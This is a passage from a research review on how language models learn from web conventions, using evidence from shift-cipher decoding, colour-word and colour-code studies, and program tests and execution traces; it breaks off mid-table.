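McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 sentences from a news site, encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and showed one short example. An answer counted only if the whole sentence was right (per cent correct):

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 76 |
| 13 | 21 | 51 |
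| Each of the other 21 | 0 | under 3 |

A person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with 2. GPT-4's wrong answers at the rare shifts were far from correct. At a shift of 10, an answer needed 68 single-character corrections on average, compared with 3.4 at a shift of 13. Some of the answers were famous quotations. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

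In a second experiment, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. The first set came from the same news site as before. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and a third by shuffling the words in each sentence of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

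This result and the previous one both concern frequency, but of different things. How common a task is depends on how often the web shows or describes that shift, while how probable an answer is depends only on how likely the decoded sentence is as English, whatever the code. Only the gap between 51 and 2 per cent (shifts of 13 and 2) is evidence about the habit of using ROT13 online. The figures of 51 and 13 per cent are both for ROT13, and McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps when GPT-4 reversed lists of words or decoded Pig Latin.

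They explain the second gap with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

The last factor matters only when the decoder is imperfect, because a perfect decoder leaves only one answer that fits the cipher text. One of the paper's deliberately odd examples ends "a bridge of their owl". Suppose the decoder gives the encoded letters a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". If "own" is a thousand times likelier than "owl" at that point in an English sentence, "own" is still about ten times likelier overall. GPT-4 did answer "own".

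The two effects are separate but interact. Practice with a shift strengthens the first factor, which is how far the cipher text narrows the choice of answer. With little practice, the cipher text barely narrows it, and the model tends to give whatever is most probable as English, which would explain the Hamlet example.

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in ROT13, because two shifts of 13 make a full turn of the 26-letter alphabet. Comparing them therefore also tests whether the output affects accuracy. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences but correctly encoded only 21 per cent. The main difference is that decoding produces English, while encoding produces strings that look like gibberish.

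### When the model writes out its steps

GPT-4 had to give those answers straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps first, here one letter at a time. McCoy and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4's scores at many shifts. The difference between its scores at shifts of 13 and 2 was then small enough to be chance, but it still scored clearly higher at 13 than at 12.

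Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the same task to separate the effects of memorising common shifts, the probability of the answer, and step-by-step reasoning that sometimes goes wrong. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on single seven-letter strings, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

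Error-prone reasoning makes a definite prediction. Suppose that the model counts through the alphabet and gets each step right with probability $q$. It can count in either direction, so a shift of $s$ takes $\min(s, 26-s)$ steps per letter, and the chance of getting all seven letters right is

$$q^{\,7\min(s,\,26-s)}$$

With $q = 0.99$, this is 75 per cent for a shift of 4, 43 per cent for 12 and 40 per cent for 13, so ROT13 should be the hardest shift. In all three models, accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and rose again at the largest shifts, but it spiked at 13.

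Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's results. With $p$ for the probability of a correct answer and $f_s$ for the frequency of shift $s$ in C4, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P(\text{cipher text}) + \beta_2 \log P(\text{answer}) + \beta_3 f_s + \beta_4 s + \beta_5 \min(s, 26-s)$$

Every term except the probability of the cipher text had a highly significant effect, so all three influences seem to be real. However, the evidence for memorisation is narrower than the significance level suggests, because a shift of 13 is far more frequent than any other, and $\beta_3$ therefore largely measures whatever is special about 13. The next most frequent shifts, 1 and 3, are also among the easiest to count.

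A more revealing result comes from comparing the letters that GPT-4 wrote down with its final answer. The figures are percentages of 100 words:

| | Common words, shift 4 | Common words, shift 13 | Nonsense, shift 4 | Nonsense, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters right | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer right | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Final answer right despite a wrong letter | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |

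GPT-4's written steps were less accurate at 13 than at 4, as the counting argument predicts, but its final answers were more accurate. It often wrote down a wrong letter and then gave the right word anyway. With common words, it could have done this by guessing the nearest English word, which probably accounts for the 34 per cent at a shift of 4. Guessing can't recover a string like "xcbrouw". The difference between 1 and 19 per cent on nonsense suggests that GPT-4 had a second route from ROT13 to plain text that it lacked for a shift of 4, and Prabhakar and colleagues draw the same conclusion. (They describe GPT-4's final answers as generally less accurate than its written letters, which is true of only one column here, so these two shifts may not be typical.)

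The written letters still helped, even with the second route. When the prompt told GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. The worked example in the prompt hardly mattered. GPT-4 did about as well when the prompt described ROT13 but the example used a shift of 14. The model had evidently learned the skill in training, and the example mainly showed it how to lay out the answer.

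Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same problem in numbers, with "5, 6, 13, 11" in place of "fgnl". It was nearly perfect at every shift, so the arithmetic didn't cause its errors with letters.

### Other explanations for the spike

ROT13 is more popular than its neighbours, and it is also its own inverse. A model therefore has only 13 swaps to learn (A with N, B with O, and so on) and learns both directions from every example. Translation pairs lack this advantage, as Qorib and colleagues found when they trained models on pairs in only one order.

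Because ROT13 is its own inverse, a model that confuses encoding with decoding will also get it right by accident. This is a serious possibility, since Prabhakar and colleagues found that at shifts of 20 to 23 GPT-4 often moved letters by the right number of places in the wrong direction. But such accidents would make the letters GPT-4 wrote out more accurate, and these were less accurate at a shift of 13 than at 4. Letter accuracy at 12, which takes almost as many steps as 13, would be a better comparison. Shifts of 1 and 3 aren't their own inverses either, yet GPT-4 decoded both far better than a shift of 2. One could isolate the effect of being self-inverse by testing a code that swaps neighbouring letters (A with B, C with D), which is also self-inverse but has no popular use.

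Tokenisation might also explain ROT13's advantage. Encoded text breaks into different tokens at different shifts, and some of these may be harder for a model to split into letters. But McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could spell 99.9 per cent of a sample of single-token words, and that a shift of 13 was still easier than a shift of 2 after they adjusted for the number of tokens in the cipher text and in the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues used only two-token answers, although the encoded versions could still break into tokens differently.

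Developers usually give frequent strings their own tokens, so counting tokens can't separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of ROT13 being widely used. If ROT13 is common enough for "gur" (ROT13 for "the") to have its own token, tokenisation would be part of how people's use of ROT13 helps the model.

It is less clear what kind of page the models learned ROT13 from. People who hide spoilers usually don't want the plain version beside them, so much of the ROT13 on forums is text without its label. Explanations of ciphers are much closer to labelled examples, because they state the rule and usually show a message in both forms. According to McCoy and colleagues, shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in such explanations, and GPT-4 did better on them than on the more common 13. This might mean that models learn as much from one explanation as from many hidden spoilers, and work that traces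 models' reasoning to documents describing procedures makes that more plausible. But GPT-3.5 scored zero at both 1 and 3 while managing 21 per cent at 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest a more mundane reason for GPT-4's scores: its training data may have contained a different mix of pages than C4 does.

Spoilers hidden in ROT13 could still have taught the models something. ROT13 is in effect another Fake-English, so a model might match its most common words to English ones without seeing the two side by side. When encoding, GPT-4 did about twice as well with ordinary sentences as with improbable ones, which fits this idea fairly well. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the ROT13 forms of particular words instead of learning the rule. Memorising words can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also decoded a quarter of the nonsense strings once it could write out its steps.

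The shift experiments therefore give good evidence that people's habit of using ROT13 made it easier for models than other shifts. They don't show how much of the benefit came from implicit supervision, through pages with the encoded and plain text side by side, and how much came from bottom-up learning on encoded text alone. To find out, researchers would have to train one model without the side-by-side pages and another without the encoded text that appears alone.

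### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long hidden chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on shifts of 13 and 12. It was about equally accurate on both when the sentences were ordinary, but did better at 13 when they were improbable.

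OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports its length in tokens, which gives a second measure of difficulty. o1 used far more tokens to undo a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, even where its accuracy on the two was nearly the same. Checking only its answers on ordinary sentences would not have revealed that it finds a shift of 13 easier.

o1's accuracy on the shift-cipher task still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues think this effect could arise while the model writes its chain of thought, as it did for GPT-4, or when it chooses between several chains and favours those that lead to a plausible sentence.

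It is unclear whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 still do better at a shift of 13 than at other shifts. A brief search found no test after o1 that compared shifts in a reasoning model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports results at a shift of 12 for two models that are not reasoning models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o got between 0 and 36 per cent of items exactly right, depending on the version of the test, and Llama got none. These results show that an ordinary chat model could still fail at an uncommon shift, but not whether it would have done better at 13.

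Current reasoning models may well decode short, ordinary sentences almost perfectly at every shift. If they can run code, as McCoy and colleagues proposed for o1's successors, a three-line program removes the difference between shifts. Without code, any advantage ROT13 still has is more likely to appear in the number of tokens a model uses to decode long, improbable messages.

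## Colour words and colour codes

Even a model trained only on text can often place orange between red and yellow. It could have learned this in two ways. The first is bottom-up, from the things writers describe with each colour word. They call flames, sunsets and autumn leaves orange, but also red or yellow, and they seldom call the sea orange.

One document convention labels colour words with numeric codes. Web designers specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 255. Orange is (255, 165, 0), or #FFA500 in base 16, where FF is 255 and A5 is 165. Red is (255, 0, 0) and yellow is (255, 255, 0), so a page that prints these names beside their codes also shows that orange's green value lies between those of red and yellow. Patel and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* that tables of such labels are pervasive in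 web text.

A model can hardly learn that #FFA500 means orange without pages about colour codes, but it could learn how colour words relate to each other with or without such pages.

### The geometry of colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared how text models represent colour words with how people see colours (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021). They used data from an earlier experiment in which 51 Americans named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the positions of the matching samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference.

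They took vectors for the same words from BERT and two similar models, using sentences such as "i have a red skirt" that were identical for every colour. Then they computed how similar each pair of words was in each space. For the text models this was a correlation between vectors. For CIELAB, with $d$ for the distance between two colours, it was

$$\text{sim} = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

which is 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.08 at 50 and practically zero at 100. Beyond a certain distance, two colours simply count as different.

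Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.24 for BERT's best layer and 0.19 on average across layers. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.24 means that BERT and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation is weak but probably real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

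The scores reported by Abdou and colleagues hardly support their claim that large pretrained models capture colour markedly better than simple ones. The fastText word embeddings scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur within three words of a colour name scored 0.17. Within the BERT family, the score did rise with size, from 0.08 for the smallest model. In a later student report, Xu and Chung found that only the largest model they tried, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, clearly beat older word embeddings.

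The simple methods' good score is evidence for the bottom-up route, because a program that only counts neighbouring words can't do arithmetic on colour codes. It treats "#FFA500" as an arbitrary string that occurs near "orange" and few other colour names, so the code does little to bring "orange" closer to "red".

A second measure gave much stronger results. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it, and fitted a linear map from these averages to CIELAB. The map explained 70 to 78 percentage points more of the variance than one fitted after shuffling the samples' positions. But almost any vectors, even random ones, would probably do well on this test. With 18 names and hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can place each name anywhere in CIELAB, and neighbouring samples usually have the same name. A map fitted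 to some green samples can therefore predict the positions of the others, even if the vectors for "green" and "blue" are far apart.

Abdou and colleagues also looked for properties of the words that predicted a good match. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse, while words that modify many different nouns matched better. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, although such statements come closest to displaying an object with its colour. With only 18 words, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

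### Removing sentences from fiction

Some studies have gone further and removed text from the training corpus. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) studied associations between colours and adjectives. Twelve people blind from birth and a larger group of sighted people had rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The researchers trained fastText on American fiction and measured where each colour fell on the same scales:

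$$\text{score(blue)} = \cos(\vec{\text{hot}} - \vec{\text{cold}},\ \vec{\text{blue}})$$

These scores predicted the ratings of both groups, though less well for the blind participants. Embeddings trained on fiction also did better than embeddings trained on Common Crawl, which was about ten times larger and presumably contained far more colour codes. Novels contain almost no colour codes, so the associations must have come from ordinary prose.

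The researchers then deleted parts of the fiction and trained again. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives, about 1 per cent of the corpus, made no measurable difference. They had also asked people to name something that fits both words of a pair, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting every sentence that contained any of the 242 answers sharply lowered the match with human ratings. These sentences made up 31 per cent of the corpus, but the loss of text alone doesn't explain the drop, since another filter removed 80 per cent and lowered the match less.

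In a follow-up, *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan recorded how much each sentence moved a colour along a scale during training. Among the thousand sentences that moved "blue" most towards "cold", only a few contained more than one of the words "blue", "cold" and "hot". One was about cold seaside air. The model had evidently linked "blue" and "cold" through things that are both.

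These experiments are good evidence that colour associations can arise without sentences that state them, at least in word embeddings. Van Paridon and colleagues acknowledge that their program gains little from two words appearing together, because it relies on similarities between words' contexts. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so it could learn more from a phrase like "his lips were blue with cold". This indirect learning may also fail for more specific facts. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) concluded in a letter that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

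### Rotating the colours

Patel and Pavlick tested whether generative models could connect colour words to colour codes, using GPT-2 in four sizes and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their prompts listed codes with their names, then gave a new code for the model to name, without any change to its weights. There were 367 names in all. In the harder version, the prompt showed the three primary colours, the three secondary colours and 57 shades close to a single one of these six, such as red, and the test colours came from elsewhere in the colour space.

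A model might pass this test by recalling the code from a web page. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated it in altered colour worlds. In a rotated world, every name keeps its distance from every other name but gets a new code. For example, one quarter turn sends

$$(r, g, b) \to (255 - g,\ r,\ b)$$

This puts red at (255, 255, 0), where yellow was, and yellow at (0, 255, 0), where green was. Orange moves to (90, 255, 0), which is still between red and yellow. A model that relied on memorised codes would give wrong answers, while one that used the relations between colours could do as well as before. In a scrambled world, Patel and Pavlick assigned the names to the codes at random, so neither memory nor the relations should help.

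They tested compass directions in the same way. The prompt showed small grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled "north" or "east" according to where the 1 was, and the model had to name directions from another part of the compass. The table shows how often the first answer was correct, in per cent:

| Model (parameters) | Colours, original | Colours, rotated | Colours, scrambled | Directions, original | Directions, rotated | Directions, scrambled |
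|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 8 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-2 (774 million) | 11 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 23 | 21 | 11 | 30 | 29 | 8 |

Guessing at random among the eight directions would score 13 per cent, so the GPT-2 models learned little or nothing about directions. GPT-3 did about as well after rotation as before and much worse after scrambling. Patel and Pavlick say in the text that its colour accuracy was over 40 per cent. That fits an easier version of the task, with examples drawn from the whole colour space, where GPT-3 scored 42 per cent in the original world, 41 in rotated worlds and 14 in scrambled ones.

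GPT-3's mistakes were also fairly sensible. Its answers were an average of 96 units away from the true colour, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random. However, when the examples included only north, south, east and west, it named combined directions such as northeast correctly 12 per cent of the time, and scrambling made almost no difference.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the rotation result as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space, because a look-up table of codes could hardly explain it. This is right about a table of the true codes, but a model could also use the examples in the prompt, by finding the one whose numbers are closest to the new code and copying its name. The copied name could often be scored as correct, because neighbouring shades often share a word and Patel and Pavlick accepted part of a name, such as "blue"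 for "navy blue". Copying would work equally well in the original and rotated worlds and fail in the scrambled one, which is the pattern GPT-3 showed.

Requiring the exact name should make copying much less useful. On this measure, GPT-3 scored 19 per cent in the original world, 18 or 20 per cent in rotated worlds (depending on the table) and 8 per cent in scrambled ones. The gap remains, but the 8 per cent is puzzling because, with about 300 unused names assigned at random, no method should find the right one more than about once in 300 tries. Either the scrambling wasn't fully random or some test colours had already appeared in the prompt.

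The words "left", "right", "up", "down", "top" and "bottom" avoid the problem of partial names because none of them contains another. GPT-3 scored 28 per cent on them in the original world, 27 per cent with opposites swapped and 13 per cent in a scrambled world, compared with 16 per cent for guessing. Some of the tested words may have appeared among the examples. Ordinary text barely distinguishes "left" from "right", but if a prompt shows where one of them lies, the model only has to know that they are opposites to place the other.

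Even if copying explains none of the colour result, rotation only stops remembered codes from helping during the test. It can't show how the model learned the relations between colours. A model that had learned from tables of codes that orange lies between red and yellow could use that knowledge just as well in a rotated world.

When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 only a colour code, with no examples, it produced the right name 7.3 per cent of the time. It might have memorised few codes, but a bare code isn't a clear request for a name. GPT-2's summaries and PaLM's translations showed that a model can perform far below its ability when the prompt is poor.

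### Judgements of colour, pitch and taste

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensations. The models' answers correlated significantly with human judgements in all six domains, and a map of the colours drawn from those answers recovered the colour wheel. The paper describes the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

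However, the study presented the colours as hexadecimal codes, so the test already depends on the convention. A model could also get many comparisons right with little knowledge of colour by comparing digits, because similar colours usually have similar codes. The pitch test has the same problem. The journal version of the study reports that GPT-4 correctly mentioned the octave in 10 of 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. But a model can learn from a music textbook that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave, without learning anything from how people describe sounds.

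Recent work has mostly used models that aren't limited to text. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of which colours go with which concepts correlated strongly with people's. They credit both the statistics of language and the colour information on the web, without separating their effects, and GPT-4 can also take images as input. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses were closer to people's, but the models tested included GPT-4o, which also handles images and sound.

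Some of the clearer evidence comes from older methods such as word2vec. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025) found that word2vec embeddings learned from text explained 62 per cent of the variation in brightness among new phrases with "dark" and 65 per cent among those with "light", while vectors that gave each word an arbitrary identity explained none.

*Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), a study of colour metaphors, found larger differences between ChatGPT and people. When asked for the opposite colour of "math", people most often chose pink and ChatGPT purple, according to Stanford GSB. Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, attributes such differences to the model's lack of perception. But people can't see an opposite colour for mathematics either, so the question may test shared cultural associations more than sight.

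None of these studies ran the decisive ablation, which is to remove colour codes from a language model's pretraining corpus and train the model again. Such a study would have to test colour words without using codes in the prompt, for instance by asking whether orange is more like red or blue. A second model could train on a corpus that kept the codes but consistently reassigned them, so that orange always had the code for some shade of blue. If that model judged orange to be close to blue, it would have learned the relation from the codes. If it still placed orange between red and yellow, the surrounding prose would have been enough to teach the relation.

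## Program code: comments, tests and the debate over meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning. Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Program code soon became important to the debate because programs have unusually precise meanings and programmers often write down what their code should produce.

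Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and something outside language. They describe it as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use $e$ to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. They also recognize a conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use the expression. This too connects expressions to something outside language, whereas a text corpus contains only the expressions.

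Bender and Koller's main illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A takes this as a sensible answer. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "sticks" with anything in the world, so it can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

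The octopus has read only two people's messages, which are much less varied than a language model's training text. A web crawl, for example, includes survival guides. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner can also generalise from patterns to new sentences, and they accept that the octopus could do this in small talk. It is hard to determine by thought experiment how far such generalisation can go.

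### Java without inputs and outputs

In a second thought experiment, about the programming language Java, Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They admit that this is unfair, but say that this is their point, because the training data lacks the information needed for the task.

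If a programming language were perfectly symmetric, a model could not learn what its commands do from code alone, because no learner could tell apart two commands that programmers used in exactly interchangeable ways. Java is less symmetric than that. For example, programmers often compare the length of a string with a maximum just before an error message such as "name too long", which gives a hint about what the length command returns. It's unclear how many programs a model could learn to run from such hints.

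The Java code on GitHub also includes unit tests, short pieces of code that run another piece and check its result. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests specify pairs of inputs and outputs, from which the meaning of Java "could conceivably be learned". But they say that learning it this way "requires a learner which has been equipped by its human developer" to identify and interpret the tests. Such a learner would have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

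They treat "TL;DR" in much the same way, arguing that declaring the cue to stand for a summary provides a training signal beyond pure form. On their view, then, a model can benefit from document conventions, provided that a human tells it what they mean. It is doubtful that a human needs to do this, because next-token prediction already penalizes a model for getting the displayed answer wrong.

### What a test puts on the page

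Consider a line from a test in Python, another programming language:

`assert len("cat") == 3`

In the test `assert len("cat") == 3`, `len` counts the characters in the string, and `assert` stops the program with an error unless the statement after it is true. Programmers usually run their tests before sharing them, so the two sides of a published test like this one are usually equal. The line therefore shows an expression beside its value, and predicting the 3 trains a model just as a labelled example would.

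A model can often predict the value without learning what `len` does. Small numbers are common in tests, so 3 is a reasonable guess. One test is also consistent with many functions. For example, `len` might count consonants and add one, which gives 3 for "cat". A second test, `assert len("banana") == 6`, rules this out, because that function would return 4. With enough varied tests, computing the value becomes the best way to predict it.

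Documentation provides similar pairs. Python manuals often show a command after three angle brackets, with its result on the next line. Comments are more like translations, because they describe code in ordinary language. Unlike a test, the comment "count the letters in the name" describes the code's purpose without giving its result for any particular name.

### What an ideal learner could get from assertions

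Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions contain enough information to learn what a language means. Their learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source of true answers, about any two expressions in any context. With $v(e \mid \kappa)$ for the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$, the oracle's answer is

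$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(e \mid \kappa) = v(e' \mid \kappa) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner uses these answers to turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which is given the context but can't query the oracle, must then use two of these representations to decide whether the expressions have the same value. If the second program is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language's meaning.

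This is possible for what Merrill and colleagues call strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear. Integer arithmetic is an example, since 2+2 is always 4. The learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the list. The first match for both 2+2 and 1+3 is 4, so the learner records the same position for both. The search always ends because every expression matches itself.

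Variables break this method. If `x` is 3 in one program and 7 in another, a number obtained without any context can't represent both values. To show that a cleverer method can also fail, Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages around programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number in place of `n`, but `M` has a fixed value that the learner doesn't know, which could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second program can determine when they are equal. Suppose the learner has asked about values of `n` up to 1,000, and they were equal every time. This would happen if `M` were infinite, but also if `M` were 1,001. The two cases differ from `n` = 1,001 onwards, and the same problem remains after any finite number of questions.

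The theorem depends on the unknown constant as well as on context. According to Merrill and colleagues, a learner that knows `M` can easily emulate the language. If `n` has a maximum, a learner can find what it needs to know about `M` by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. Ordinary Python also has variables, but its rules don't contain an unknown constant. The theorem shows that assertions don't always suffice for perfect emulation, but it leaves open whether they would suffice for most Python programs.

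Pretraining differs from this setting in ways that make learning both harder and easier. A language model can't choose its questions and learns from the tests that programmers happened to write, which mostly display equal values and are occasionally wrong. It also doesn't search through all possible strings, so the positive theorem gives little reason to expect it to learn what the ideal learner could. But emulation allows no mistakes, while a model could be very useful even if it sometimes ran a program incorrectly. It also has comments, manuals and meaningful variable names to learn from, which the ideal learner lacks.

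### A robot, five commands and their results

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested real learning on a very small scale. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which commands steer a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands (move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up) and no loops or conditions. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and put five examples before each program. Each example showed a random starting grid and the grid that resulted from running the program.

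They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. When given new examples at the end of training, it wrote a program that fitted them 92.4 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent halfway through training.

While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations and ran the program command by command to find the robot's state. They trained probes on the activations to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, and probes with one and two more layers scored 79.1 and 82.3 per cent. The training text had shown the grids before and after each program but not the intermediate ones.

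These scores could have a less interesting explanation. The activations might contain only a list of the commands, and the probe, which trains on correct answers, might learn to follow them itself. Jin and Rinard therefore reinterpreted the programs without changing their text. One reinterpretation swapped left and right. The other gave every command a new effect, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They trained new probes on the same activations to predict the robot's state under the new rules:

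| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One further layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two further layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard argue that if the activations contained only the program text, all the rules should have been equally easy to probe for. The lower scores for the new rules suggest that the model represented something about the real ones. However, the right-hand column isn't a perfectly fair comparison. The two marker commands don't affect anything the probes predict under the real rules, but they turn the robot under the reassigned rules, so the probe has more changes to track. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the gap in scores is small. A small gap is expected because the robot's path is mostly a mirror image of the real one, and a probe can work it out from the real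 state.

The example grids might explain some of that gap too. They show where the robot ends up under the real rules, so a model could carry this information into its activations without tracing the program. In an appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced all the resulting grids with empty ones. For the robot's state one command earlier, the real rules' advantage over the swapped ones fell from 1.7–4.5 points to 0.1–0.7. They still conclude that the model can interpret programs without seeing the results, partly because the reassigned rules remained clearly harder. But the gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the displayed results to tell left from right. This evidence is not conclusive, because they also made the model follow the original program instead of writing its own, and the empty grids were unlike anything in its training.

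Recall of the training data seems to explain less. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model had never seen a grid that resulted from a shorter one. The largest probe still predicted the robot's position 74.9 per cent of the time after five commands, compared with 73.6 per cent after six. The evidence is weak for Jin and Rinard's further claim that the activations anticipate the effects of commands not yet written. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent for assuming that the robot's state would not change. One command ahead, that assumption did better than the probe, although it used the exact current state.

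The five examples before each program were a form of label, since each gave an input and the correct output, as a unit test does. The researchers added them deliberately, so they don't meet the strict definition of implicit supervision, but they show what tests in a natural corpus might teach. Because the model saw these examples, the experiment doesn't contradict the Java thought experiment, which withholds inputs and outputs. If the random programs used all five commands equally often, a model trained on the programs alone couldn't have learned which command did what, because the commands would have been interchangeable.

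Jin and Rinard have a good answer to the second part of the concession. Their model was an ordinary transformer with an ordinary training objective and nothing added to help it identify or interpret the examples, yet it learned to use them. It also learned something about the steps between input and output, for which it had no labels.

### Training on every step

Developers can supply those missing steps with an execution trace, which records what happens as a program runs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes a trace as a sequence of actions and states. Suppose a function sets `y` to `x + 1` and returns `y`. If `x` starts at 3, the trace shows `x` as 3, then `y` as 4, and finally a returned value of 4. A test of this function would show only the 3 and the 4. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when Nye and colleagues trained transformers to predict intermediate states, as *Towards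 a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) recounts.

Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model uses traces on a much larger scale. *CWM* (2025) argues that predicting code as text is not enough, because a programmer must also know what the code does when it runs. The developers collected traces of more than 120 million Python functions, using automatically generated inputs. They also ran the unit tests of more than 21,000 code repositories and recorded the local variables after each line, so that a test supplies a long series of values rather than the single one it displays.

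To measure the benefit, they trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens of general data and then on 1 trillion tokens of different mixtures. They tested whether the models could predict the output of a short Python function, find an input that produces a given output, and repair bugs in real software. The scores are percentages:

| Special data in the last phase | Predicting outputs | Finding inputs | Repairing bugs |
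|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and recorded work by AI agents | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

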